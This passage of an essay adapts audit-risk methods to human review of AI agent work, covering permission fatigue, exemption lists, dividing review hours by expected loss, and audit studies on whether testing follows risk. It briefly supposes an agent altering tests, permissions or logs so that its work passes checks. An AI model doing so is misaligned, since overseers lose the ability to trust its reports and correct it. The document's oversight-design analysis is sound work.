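The usual reply to the objection is to keep the list short, which would reduce fatigue but wouldn't make people check each command properly. The testers who had seen few requests still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. People do seem to engage more with fewer, larger questions. For example, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

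Auditors' compulsory tests avoid part of this problem because an auditor can't complete them by pressing a button. The auditor has to confirm that the list of journal entries is complete, select some, and record the result. A review process for agent work could likewise require the reviewer to open the list of records the agent would delete and note how many there are and whose they are. That takes a few minutes per action, which is practical for 40 actions a week but not for 5,000.

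People also bypass checks that they find too frequent. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests off. Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, which seems plausible, but an interruption can come too late to prevent an irreversible action.

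### Taking an entry off the list

A list that can only grow will eventually be too long to take seriously. The revenue presumption suggests a remedy. A team can exempt a particular kind of action if someone records a reason that others can check:

| Always checked | What the reviewer examines | Possible reason for an exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions | Everything the agent will delete or change | Someone has recently restored the same data from a backup |
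| Messages, files and payments to outsiders | The recipient and the final content or amount | The team fixed both in advance |
| Use of credentials | The system's own log of which account the agent used | The agent can reach only a key limited to this task |
| Claims that nothing else confirms | The original records, or a repeat of the step | A log that the agent can't edit now confirms the claim |
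| Changes to tests, permissions or logs | The old and new versions side by side | None |

The last row has no exemption for the same reason that auditors can't rebut the risk of management override. Any argument for an exemption would rely on the tests and logs working, and the agent may have changed them.

Taken literally, though, that row could make the list long again. In the small sample from Amplifying, 40.8% of Codex's merged pull requests touched tests. At that rate, about 24 of the team lead's sixty code changes would too. Many of those probably only add tests for new features, so the team can narrow the row to changes that delete or weaken an existing test. Running the new code against a protected copy of the old tests should find most of these changes.

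AWS recommends limiting standing approvals, in which a person approves a kind of action once and the agent then repeats it without asking. Each approval should cover a specific command or resource, and the team should be able to revoke it. The riskiest actions should either be ineligible or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. AWS also advises against approving every future action of one type without further limits. An exemption for "delivery notices that use the standard wording and the address in the order" is narrow enough to be sensible, but one for "emails to customers" is too broad.

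Exempt actions still need occasional, unpredictable checks. A reviewer might draw two of the week's delivery notices at random and compare them with the orders, then check a different kind of exempt action the following week. If a notice went to the wrong address, the recorded reason for the exemption was wrong or no longer holds, and delivery notices go back on the list of actions that are always checked.

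## Dividing limited review hours among tasks

After the required checks, a reviewer must decide how to divide the remaining hours. Under the audit rule in *Materiality and Audit Risk*, audit risk must be low for each assertion, regardless of how much loss an error there would cause. The alternative is to spend each hour where it prevents the most *expected loss*, which is the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause. The two rules can lead to very different reviews of the same work.

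### Three tasks and four hours

A reviewer has four hours to check three deliverables from an agent. Task A is a change to billing software, Task B is a staff rota, and Task C is a sales forecast the company uses to decide how much stock to buy. The error rates already account for automated checks. Each hour of review catches 60% of the errors that remain, so two hours of review leave 16% (0.4 × 0.4) of the errors uncaught.

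With acceptable risk at 5%, the reviewer can miss 0.05 / 0.05, or 100%, of the errors in A under the audit formula, so A gets no review. For B and C, the reviewer can miss at most 0.05 / 0.30, or 17%, and meeting that limit takes about two hours for each task.

To follow the other rule, the reviewer works out how much expected loss each further hour would prevent:

| Hour spent on the task | Task A | Task B | Task C |
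|---|---|---|---|
| First | $6,000 | $360 | $9,000 |
| Second | $2,400 | $144 | $3,600 |
| Third | $960 | $58 | $1,440 |

The four largest amounts are the first two hours on C and the first two on A. The results are:

| Task | Chance and cost of an error | Expected loss with no review | Left by the audit rule | Left by the expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5%, $200,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 (no review) | $1,600 (2 hours) |
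| B | 30%, $2,000 | $600 | $96 (2 hours) | $600 (no review) |
| C | 30%, $50,000 | $15,000 | $2,400 (2 hours) | $2,400 (2 hours) |
| Total | | $25,600 | about $12,500 | $4,600 |

Both rules treat the forecast the same way. They differ on where the reviewer should spend two hours, which would prevent about $500 of loss on the rota or $8,400 on the billing change.

An auditor would probably still test A, since the PCAOB has not let auditors rely on low risk assessments alone. But the formula doesn't show how much testing A should get.

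### Repairing the audit rule

Part of the problem is that the example treats a $2,000 error as material. Under the PCAOB's *AU Section 312*, an older US standard, auditors had no responsibility to plan their work to find immaterial misstatements. Raising the materiality threshold to $10,000 would remove the rota from review and free two hours.

The formula doesn't assign those two hours to the billing change, because a 5% risk still meets a 5% target. It also treats a $200,000 error the same as a $10,000 one, since both are above the threshold. If the reviewer leaves the hours unused, the expected loss is $13,000, slightly more than before, because nobody now checks the rota. If the reviewer spends them on the forecast, the expected loss is still almost $11,000.

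Lowering the acceptable risk for A fixes this. At 1%, the reviewer can miss only 20% of A's errors, which requires about 1.8 hours of review. Setting C's acceptable risk at 4% gives C about 2.2 hours. This uses all four hours and leaves an expected loss of $2,000 in A, $2,000 in C and $600 in the rota, for the same $4,600 total.

The 1% and 4% come from a simple formula:

Acceptable risk = tolerable expected loss / cost of an error

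With $2,000 as the tolerable loss per task, the result is 1% for A, 4% for C and 100% for B. A team can therefore use the audit formula and still divide its hours by expected loss. Equal remaining losses are the right target only when an hour of review catches the same share of errors on every task. Otherwise, the reviewer has to go back to comparing how much loss the next hour would prevent on each task.

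### Which estimates matter

The obvious objection is that nobody knows an error in the billing change would cost $200,000. Fortunately, the estimate doesn't need to be very good. Changing one input at a time, the four hours still split evenly between A and C over these ranges:

| Estimate | Value in the example | Range that gives the same split |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error in A | 5% | 3% to 19% |
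| Cost of an error in A | $200,000 | $120,000 to $750,000 |
| Chance of an error in B | 30% | Any |
| Cost of an error in B | $2,000 | Up to $13,300 |
| Chance of an error in C | 30% | 8% to 50% |
| Cost of an error in C | $50,000 | $13,300 to $83,300 |
| Share of errors each hour catches | 60% | 33% to 94% |

Fifty past forecasts with 15 errors would put C's error rate between 18% and 45%, with 95% confidence, which is well inside its range.

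Reviewers mostly need the right order of magnitude for the cost of an error, and even a bad estimate may do limited damage. A reviewer who thinks an error in A would cost $20,000, a tenth of the true figure, moves one hour from A to C and leaves an expected loss of $5,560 instead of $4,600. One who thinks it would cost $2 million moves an hour from C to A and leaves $7,240. Both do much better than the audit rule, which gives A no review whether an error there would cost $20,000 or $20 million.

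A team without estimates can start with rough ones and improve them. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes a method in which each human check both improves an answer and gives information about how reliable the AI is on that task. Later checks go to the tasks where another check would reduce error the most for its cost.

The catch rate matters much more for the number of hours a team needs than for how it divides them. If each hour catches 40% of the remaining errors instead of 60%, the best split is the same, but the expected loss after four hours is $9,600. Meeting the audit rule would take about seven hours for B and C. *READY or Not* (2026) tested 496 policies for deciding which of an agent's cases go to a person. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to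 76%. At 80%, 311 of the policies sent every case to a person. A team can guess its catch rate when choosing what to read first, but should measure it before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

Catch rates can also differ between tasks. If an hour catches only 5% of the errors in the billing change, all four hours should go to the forecast. That leaves nearly $10,000 of expected loss in the billing change, so the reviewer should also look for a better way to check it, such as recalculating some old invoices with the new code.

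Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested the idea that reviewers should prioritize errors they can correct. They ranked 720 AI answers, half of them wrong, by the risk of an error multiplied by how correctable and how serious it was likely to be. The top 144 answers included almost the same number of wrong ones as the top 144 ranked by risk alone. But about 102 of the wrong answers in the combined ranking were correctable from the available evidence, compared with 43 in the risk-only ranking.

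However, the share of error left unreviewed, weighted by seriousness, rose from 55% to 67%, because the serious errors were often the hard ones to correct. The ranking's advantage also depended on the estimates of correctability. It survived random changes of up to 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, in 94% of trials, but raising all the estimates by 0.2 eliminated it. Park and colleagues planted the errors themselves, used fixed rules to decide which were correctable, and gave no credit for rejecting an answer. A reviewer of agent work can usually send a deliverable back, so correctability probably matters less there than in their test.

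The calculation also leaves out the learning that comes from reviews. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents a model in which reviewing work can make the reviewer more skilled, and a successful correction can improve the AI. Suppose the agent writes a rota every week, the other two tasks are one-offs, and catching one error leads to a fix that halves the rota's error rate for 50 weeks. The fix would save $15,000. An hour spent reviewing the rota has an 18% chance of catching an error, so it is worth about $2,700 on top of the $360 it saves this week, which is more than the value of the second hour on the billing change.

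### Putting prices on agent errors

Two studies from 2026 attach money to agent errors, but neither had records of actual losses across many deployments to test its figures against.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, wanted to know how an insurer could price an agent's mistakes. They scored each step in an agent's log for risk, with steps that can't change anything scoring zero, and combined the scores with what the customer had at stake. For a simulated set of customers, they assumed these failure rates and losses:

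| Type of work | Chance of failure | Average loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 15% | $501,000 | $75,000 |
| Coding | 12% | $24,300 | $2,900 |
| Web and support | 10% | $13,400 | $1,300 |
| Documents | 7% | $4,100 | $290 |

The chance of failure roughly doubles from the bottom row to the top, while the average loss rises more than a hundredfold. If real losses vary anything like this much, dividing review hours by the chance of failure alone ignores most of the difference between tasks.

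Xu and colleagues also applied their method to 1,000 real logs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks. It rated 117 logs as high risk and 12 as low, which leaves 871 in the middle. The dollar estimates were more useful for choosing what to review. The rule was to review a task if the expected loss avoided was greater than the cost of the review, which they set between $20 and $220 depending on the customer:

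| Policy | Share of tasks reviewed | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Review when the avoided loss exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,100 |
| Review every deletion, database action and financial action | 25.7% | $5,000 |
| Follow a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | $3,100 |

The risk score was weak at predicting which tasks would fail. Its AUROC on 5,000 logs was 0.637, about the same as the best of the agents' forecasts of their own success. The rule may have been selective more because customers had different amounts at stake. The average ranged from $2,000 in the least exposed group to $250,000 in the most exposed.

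Xu and colleagues describe these results as evidence about how to rank policies, not about what agent errors cost. They had no insurance claims data, so they estimated losses from public incidents and assumptions. An expert accepted 295 of 300 suggested labels unchanged, which supports how they sorted the logs but not the dollar amounts. They also used the same loss estimates to choose which tasks to review and to measure how well the reviews worked, which favours their rule.

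In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) offer a more general theory. They multiply the chance that a system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the average size of the harm. This is close to multiplying the audit formula by the average size of the harm, since a failure leads to harm when both the controls and the reviewer miss it.

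They show that a budget reduces expected loss the most when the last dollar spent on preventing failures reduces it as much as the last dollar spent on stopping failures from causing harm. A reviewer can apply this by comparing another hour of review with an hour spent on the agent's instructions. After two hours reviewing the forecast, a third hour would save $1,440. An hour spent writing clearer instructions before the agent started would have saved $1,600 if it had cut the agent's error rate from 30% to 10%.

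Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of faulty software. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure causes harm, and infer that each software deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But a single disaster can't establish that probability, because the firm may have made hundreds of deployments without trouble. Under their assumptions, better testing would have cut the expected loss to $45 million and better oversight only to $74 million, yet they conclude that the firm should have shifted spending toward oversight. They leave testing the theory against real incidents to future work.

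They also give an invented example of a lender that makes 1,000 automated credit decisions a month. Human review costs $100,000 a month and, if reviewers catch 85% of the failures, brings a net benefit of $950,000. If reviewers caught only 44%, as experts did when checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos, the net benefit would fall to $335,000. Review would still be worthwhile, but a lender that had assumed 85% would have overestimated the net benefit almost threefold.

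### Why a team might keep the audit rule

The audit rule needs no estimate of loss beyond a judgment about what is material. This makes it useful for new kinds of work, where a loss estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred. It also gives reviewers on a deadline one less number to adjust, since a reviewer who wants to skip the billing change can always find a reason to estimate a small loss from an error there.

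Writing even a rough cost estimate, such as "$200,000", beside the billing change may help the reviewer pay attention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It describes five experiments in which people engaged more with checking an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

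A stronger reason for the audit rule is that the person estimating the loss may not be the one who bears it. The $2,000 for a faulty rota might cover only the company's bill for temporary workers. If a hundred employees also had to cancel trips at $400 each, the true cost would be $42,000, and the rota should get one of the four hours. Under the audit rule, it gets two hours either way, as long as the materiality threshold isn't based only on the company's losses. Auditors likewise judge materiality by the effect on users' decisions, not by the auditors' own losses.

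Using the same risk limit for everyone is also easier to defend afterwards. CPAI's *The risk suite*, written for accountants who buy liability insurance, reports that clients tend to blame auditors who failed to point out a control weakness that may have enabled an employee's theft. A reviewer who skipped the rota would have to tell the staff that their problem had been valued beforehand at only $600, while one who followed the audit rule could point to a limit the team had set for all its work. This defence would be much less convincing to an owner whose company had just lost $200,000 on a billing change nobody had read.

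A team can keep some of this protection by guaranteeing a minimum review for any task that other people rely on. In the example, one hour for the rota would have to come from the billing change, which would raise the company's expected loss from $4,600 to $6,640. The team can decide whether protecting the staff is worth about $2,000 in additional expected loss.

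## Whether testing follows assessed risk in practice

An auditor who rates a client as risky should test more, test differently or send more experienced people. Since the 1980s, researchers have compared auditors' risk ratings with the work those auditors planned or did. In several studies, riskier clients got more work. But when a client's risk changed, its audit plan often changed little.

### One client over several years

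*Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?* (Luo, 2011) reviews the early research, much of which used files from real audits. In Bedard (1989), auditors who changed their tests mostly cited the quality of the client's controls or good past results. Inherent risk was not significantly associated with changes in the plan.

Mock and Wright (1993) found no significant association between the kind of test and risk, either to the whole audit or to particular accounts. The amount of testing varied with some risk factors, especially the number of errors in earlier years, but it didn't respond to changes in a client's risk from one year to the next. In a 1999 follow-up, they found some link between changes in risk and the kind of test, but the amount of testing still followed the previous year's amount more closely than it followed changes in risk. Luo cites Quadackers and colleagues (1996) as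 evidence of similarly static audit plans in the Netherlands.

Suppose an auditor spends 40 hours a year checking a company's inventory, and the company moves half of it to a warehouse with a new computer system. Mock and Wright's results suggest that the auditor will probably still plan close to 40 hours for the next year. Even a direct warning may not change the plan. In an experiment by Glover and colleagues (2000), a high proportion of auditors were reluctant to revise their plans after a comparison of figures revealed a large, unexpected change in the accounts.

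### One client compared with another

Comparisons between clients show more response to risk. O'Keefe and colleagues (1994) found that higher inherent risk went with more hours from junior staff and seniors, but not from managers or partners. Bell and colleagues (2008) studied 165 audits from 2002, after the introduction of an approach that starts from threats to the client's business, and found that hours at every rank rose with assessed business risk. Business risk covers more than the chance of a misstatement, so some of the extra hours may reflect other worries, such as whether the client would survive.

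Zimbelman (1997) ran an experiment in which some auditors had to assess the risk of fraud separately. When fraud risk was higher, they planned more tests of the same kind. This may help against accidental errors, but not against a fraud like the invented supplier whose payments stay below the auditor's cut-off.

*Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing* (Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen, 2008) examined 78 audits, mostly of technology companies, done by one office of a large firm from 1996 to 1999. It looked only at revenue, which the firm's partners considered especially risky. Auditors spent more hours on revenue when control risk was higher. According to the tables, revenue's share of total audit hours averaged 8.2% and rose 3.9 percentage points with each step up in control risk, such as from low to medium.

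The article's text and tables give different coefficients, but in both, higher control risk went with more hours. The article also defines its scale for the persuasiveness of evidence in two opposite ways, so its finding about the kind of evidence is hard to use.

Both sets of results could be true. A firm may set a larger budget when it takes on a risky client and then repeat that budget every year. Hours would then be higher for riskier clients but would hardly change from year to year for any one client. The audits that Blay and colleagues studied can't show whether this happened, because none was a first-year audit.

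A team that reviews agent work could easily fall into the same pattern. It might decide in January to read payment code carefully and documentation quickly, and still be doing so in October, after the agent's model has changed twice.

### Ten Chinese firms

Luo also compared clients, but found that testing varied little with assessed risk. Ten Chinese accounting firms, none among the four largest international firms, supplied data on 113 audits of 2007 accounts. Luo analysed the 104 audits of manufacturers. The auditors rated each client's risk from 1 to 9, and Luo counted anything above 3 as higher risk.

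| | Lower-risk clients | Higher-risk clients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of hours worked by seniors | 36% | 23% |
| Share of hours worked by juniors | 37% | 55% |
| Materiality, as a share of total assets | 0.45% | 0.27% |
| Threshold for recording an error, as a share of total assets | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Corrections the client accepted, as a share of errors found | 97% | 80% |

Total hours didn't rise significantly with risk after allowing for the client's size and the audit firm. The kinds of test didn't change consistently either. The mix of staff changed in the opposite direction from what the standards intend, and Luo suggests this may be because auditors added routine work.

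The auditors lowered their materiality thresholds for riskier clients, from 0.45% to 0.27%. That drop should also have led to about two-thirds more testing, but the auditors apparently became stricter about the errors they found without doing much more testing.

The auditors also found about as many errors at higher-risk clients as at lower-risk ones. The clients they rated as riskier may not have had more errors, or the auditors may have missed the extra ones. The data don't show which. Luo cites Waller (1993), which found only a weak association between inherent risk ratings and the errors auditors detected. If risk ratings are a poor guide to where the errors are, an auditor loses little by ignoring them.

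Results from these firms may not generalise far. Half of the audits took 80 hours or less, which leaves little room to move hours around. Partners told Luo that they turn away clients they consider very risky, so few clients scored above 7. Luo recruited the firms through personal contacts, and the audit teams filled in the forms themselves.

### Evidence since 2015

*Gauging risk assessment and response processes* (Journal of Accountancy, 2020) describes a survey of 83 experienced auditors at 21 firms. Each auditor recalled up to two important risks from one recent audit and what their team had done about them. Only 41% had changed their overall approach, mostly by changing who did the work rather than which procedures they used. Teams were more likely to add experienced staff for ordinary risks and unpredictable tests for fraud risks.

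Almost all of these risks had also existed the year before, so the previous year's plan may already have dealt with many of them. The teams tested the accounts directly for 154 of 156 risks, and the researchers concluded that the auditors were following the standards. Mark Beasley, one of the researchers, still wondered whether auditors are "lulled into their routine approach" when a known risk has never caused a problem. The answers also came from memory, and people asked how they responded to a risk may tend to recall a response even if they made none.

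*Taking the risk out of risk assessment* (Journal of Accountancy, 2018) reports that in 2016 more than one in ten firms in the AICPA's peer-review programme failed to comply with the standard on assessing risk or the standard on responding to it. The reviewers saw many cases in which auditors assessed the risks because they had to and then ignored the assessment when choosing their tests, though the problem isn't necessarily common.

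In *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy*, Bonner and Majors (2025) write that PCAOB data suggest a recent increase in risk assessment deficiencies. The PCAOB had made risk assessment an inspection priority, so part of the increase may come from inspectors looking for them more closely. Inspectors may also miss errors that only someone who knows the client well would notice.

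The older finding that this year's plan tends to follow last year's therefore still seems credible, but the newer support comes from recollection, inspections and experiments rather than new measurements of hours like Mock and Wright's. The broader claim that auditors ignore risk was already hard to reconcile with the audits Bell and Blay studied.

### Last year's answer as the default

Auditors can fail to respond to a change in risk because they never record the change. Many firms give their staff workpapers that already contain last year's ratings and evidence. Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018) found that auditors with prefilled workpapers were worse at spotting changes in risk than auditors with blank ones.

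Bonner and Majors repeated the experiment with 111 junior auditors and tested a remedy. Each auditor read about a client and rated 19 risk factors, 14 of which had changed since the previous year. Everyone could look up last year's ratings, but only half found them already filled in. For some auditors, the fictional firm they worked for also provided guidance to focus on whether each risk had gone up, gone down or stayed the same, rather than on its exact rating, and explained why the direction mattered.

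| Workpaper | Changed risks rated in the right direction (of 14) | Unchanged risks given the same rating (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Prefilled, with guidance | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.11 | 3.89 |

Without the guidance, auditors with prefilled workpapers assessed only about half of the changed risks correctly. Bonner and Majors give three possible reasons for keeping the old rating: the rating seems to have the firm's approval, people regret a mistake less if they made it by doing nothing, and keeping the rating takes less effort. They found some evidence for the first and third. Their measures of regret did not separate doing nothing from acting, so the second remains untested.

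The prefilled form helps with risks that haven't changed. At the accuracy rates in the first two rows, it produces more correct ratings overall unless more than about 62% of the risks have changed. Far fewer probably change in most years. The case against the form depends on a missed change being worse than a false alarm, which is plausible when the risk has gone up.

The guidance offers a way to keep most of both advantages. It brought the prefilled group almost level with the blank group on changed risks and did no clear harm on unchanged ones. The evidence that it helped the prefilled group more than the blank group was only marginally significant, so another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

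A review form for agent work that is pre-filled with the last deliverable's "low" risk rating creates a similar default. The team could keep the old rating on the form and ask the reviewer to choose "higher", "lower" or "the same" before continuing. A new model, a new kind of input or wider permissions would be obvious reasons to choose "higher".

### Partners, inspectors and sampling rules

Even an auditor who rates the risk correctly may have reasons not to act on it. In an experiment by Bierstaker and Wright (2004), which Luo summarises, auditors planned more hours and tests for higher risks when the partner preferred effectiveness, but not when the partner preferred efficiency. A team lead who praises reviewers for clearing the queue by Friday may unintentionally discourage them from spending more effort on riskier work.

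The prospect of inspection can lead auditors to plan hours for the wrong accounts. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarises an experiment with 182 experienced auditors. When they thought inspectors were likely to look at trade receivables, the money customers owe, they planned about seven more hours for that account, although its risk of misstatement was the same. They took hours away from accounts with a higher risk of misstatement but a lower risk of inspection.

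The summary suggests more random inspections, so that auditors have less reason to guess where inspectors will look. A company that checks its reviewers' approvals could also choose more of them at random. If the security team always examines changes labelled "login" and never examines changes to invoices, reviewers will probably learn to review login changes carefully and invoice changes quickly.

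The sampling policies of large firms are a less convincing cause. The six firms surveyed by Christensen and colleagues let the required confidence vary a lot with risk. One used 30% when inherent and control risk were low and analytical procedures worked well, and 95% when the risks were significant, controls were weak and analytical procedures didn't help. If the auditor expects no errors, the sample for 95% confidence must be more than eight times as large as the sample for 30%. Even at the firm with the narrowest range, from 63% to 95%, the largest sample would be about three times the smallest.

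Some firm policies do make testing less responsive to risk. One firm required auditors to test at least 25 revenue items at companies under PCAOB rules, so a company whose risk called for 10 items got the same sample as one whose risk called for 25. None of the six firms approached tests of details differently for these companies than for others, which surprised Christensen and colleagues because listed companies carry a higher risk of lawsuits and inspections. But the policies left auditors plenty of room to respond to risk, so a failure to vary testing with risk probably has other causes.

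### When a fixed plan is enough

An audit plan that stays the same when assessed risk rises may still be adequate. Suppose a firm accepts an audit risk of 5% and its standard tests miss 10% of material errors. The tests are adequate as long as the combined inherent and control risk is no more than 50%. If that combined risk doubles from 20% to 40%, the acceptable detection risk falls from 25% to 12.5%, and the standard tests still meet it. A researcher comparing these audits would see risk double and hours stay the same, even though every audit met its target.

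On this reading, auditors do too much work at low-risk clients, which wastes money but doesn't put the audit opinion at risk. This is plausible for firms that turn away their riskiest prospects, as Luo's did, and it fits the survey in which nearly all the risks were familiar. An audit firm might prefer one strong standard plan to many tailored ones, because junior staff can learn it and supervisors can easily see when someone has skipped a step.

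The explanation fails if the risk is too high for the standard tests. At a combined risk of 80%, the auditor may miss at most 6.25% of errors, so tests that miss 10% are not enough.

Relying on standard tests assumes that they are the right kind for each client. The peer-review article in Journal of Accountancy describes two manufacturers whose recorded stock may not exist. At one, theft has risen sharply, so the auditor should pick expensive items that are easy to sell. At the other, the problem lies in how the company records deliveries, so a random sample and more time watching deliveries at the end of the year may work better. An auditor who uses the random sample at both could spend hours at the first company counting items that are unlikely to be stolen.

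Most of the studies of hours and procedures can't show whether a fixed plan was sufficient or careless, because they didn't measure how many errors each plan would miss.

### What the data on agent review show

The equivalent question for agent work is whether reviewers look more closely at the changes most likely to do damage. Two sources from 2026 have data on how code review changed as output grew, but neither answers this question.

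He and colleagues (July 2026) report on 802 developers whose pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline, while merge and revert rates stayed flat. A revert undoes a merged change, so a flat revert rate is mildly reassuring, but the rate reflects only problems that somebody noticed and chose to fix by reverting. A flat rate also means more reverts in total, because more changes are merged. For example, if 2% of changes are reverted, 100 changes lead to two reverts and 209 lead to about four.

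Bodkin and colleagues measured review more directly, using merged pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 of these pull requests. They compared the first quarter of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the nine months to June 2026. "Fleet" accounts are those that merged at least 300 pull requests in any one quarter, usually with automation.

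| Pull requests | Share reviewed by another person | Comments per 1,000 lines by June 2026, compared with early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | About 80%, much as in early 2024 | 46% |
| AI use detected | Typically 8 points lower | 36% |
| Fleet accounts | Below 30%, from about 50% | Much lower, but few had any comments |

The gap of 8 points disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The figure for fleet accounts fell less, to about 40%, among projects that were active throughout. The drop in comments is harder to dismiss because it was well outside the margin of error both with and without detected AI use, although some of the changes in the first row probably involved undetected AI use.

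Bodkin and colleagues plausibly interpret the drop as a sign of reduced attention, but reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before and spreading them over far more code. The typical regular contributor who used AI submitted about three times as much code as in early 2024, and three times the code at 36% of the comment rate gives about 9% more comments in total. This is only a rough check, because the two figures don't cover exactly the same changes.

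A fall in comments per line may not matter if much of the extra code is routine tests and boilerplate, because reviewers could still be studying the important parts as closely as ever. Similarly, reviewing fewer than 30% of the changes from fleet accounts may be sensible if most are automatic version updates, but not if they alter how a model is trained.

Averages don't show whether review effort follows risk. Suppose two teams each spend ten hours reviewing 100 changes, 20 of which are risky. One team spends six minutes on every change, while the other adjusts for risk, spending 18 minutes on each risky change and three on each of the rest. Both average six minutes per change, and they could easily have the same number of comments per line and the same merge rate.

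### How to find out

A study of this question would need a risk rating for each change, made before the review by someone other than the reviewer, and a measure of scrutiny that doesn't depend on what the reviewer finds. The number of comments is a poor measure because a reviewer who reads every change equally closely will still comment more on bad ones. Review time is better, but large changes take longer to read and are often riskier, so researchers should compare changes of similar size.

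Seeded errors would make the test much stronger. The researchers could plant the same kind of mistake, such as a limit that is off by one, in both high-risk and low-risk changes, and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose that 10% of the low-risk changes and 40% of the high-risk ones normally still contain a material error after the automated tests. With audit risk at 5%, reviewers need to catch at least half of the errors in the first group and 87.5% in the second. Possible results include:

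| Caught in low-risk changes | Caught in high-risk changes | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 90% | Scrutiny follows risk, and both groups meet the target |
| 90% | 90% | Scrutiny doesn't follow risk, but both groups meet the target |
| 60% | 60% | Scrutiny doesn't follow risk, and the high-risk group misses the target |
| 20% | 70% | Scrutiny follows risk, but both groups miss the target |

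The second row shows the fixed plan that happens to be good enough, which the studies of audit hours couldn't identify. The last row shows that responding to risk is not sufficient in itself.

The researchers would need about 80 seeded changes in each group to have an 80% chance of telling a true catch rate of 60% from one of 80%. A team that seeds two changes a week would take more than a year and a half, so several teams would have to take part.

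The study should also follow the same reviewers through a change in risk, since auditors seem to respond least to such changes. Elder and Allen (2003) studied auditors over time in this way in *A Longitudinal Field Investigation of Auditor Risk Assessments and Sample Size Decisions*. For agent work, the researchers could record review times before and after a team switches models or lets its agent work on a new part of the code. If an independent risk rating of the agent's changes rises but review times do not, the reviewers are probably following old habits. Giving half of the reviewers a form with the old rating filled in and the other half a blank form would show whether the filled-in rating contributes to this.

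Reviewers would have to know about the study, and they might then put their effort where they expect the researchers to look, as the auditors did with inspectors. The researchers could reduce this problem by recording every review and not saying which kinds of change they plan to compare.
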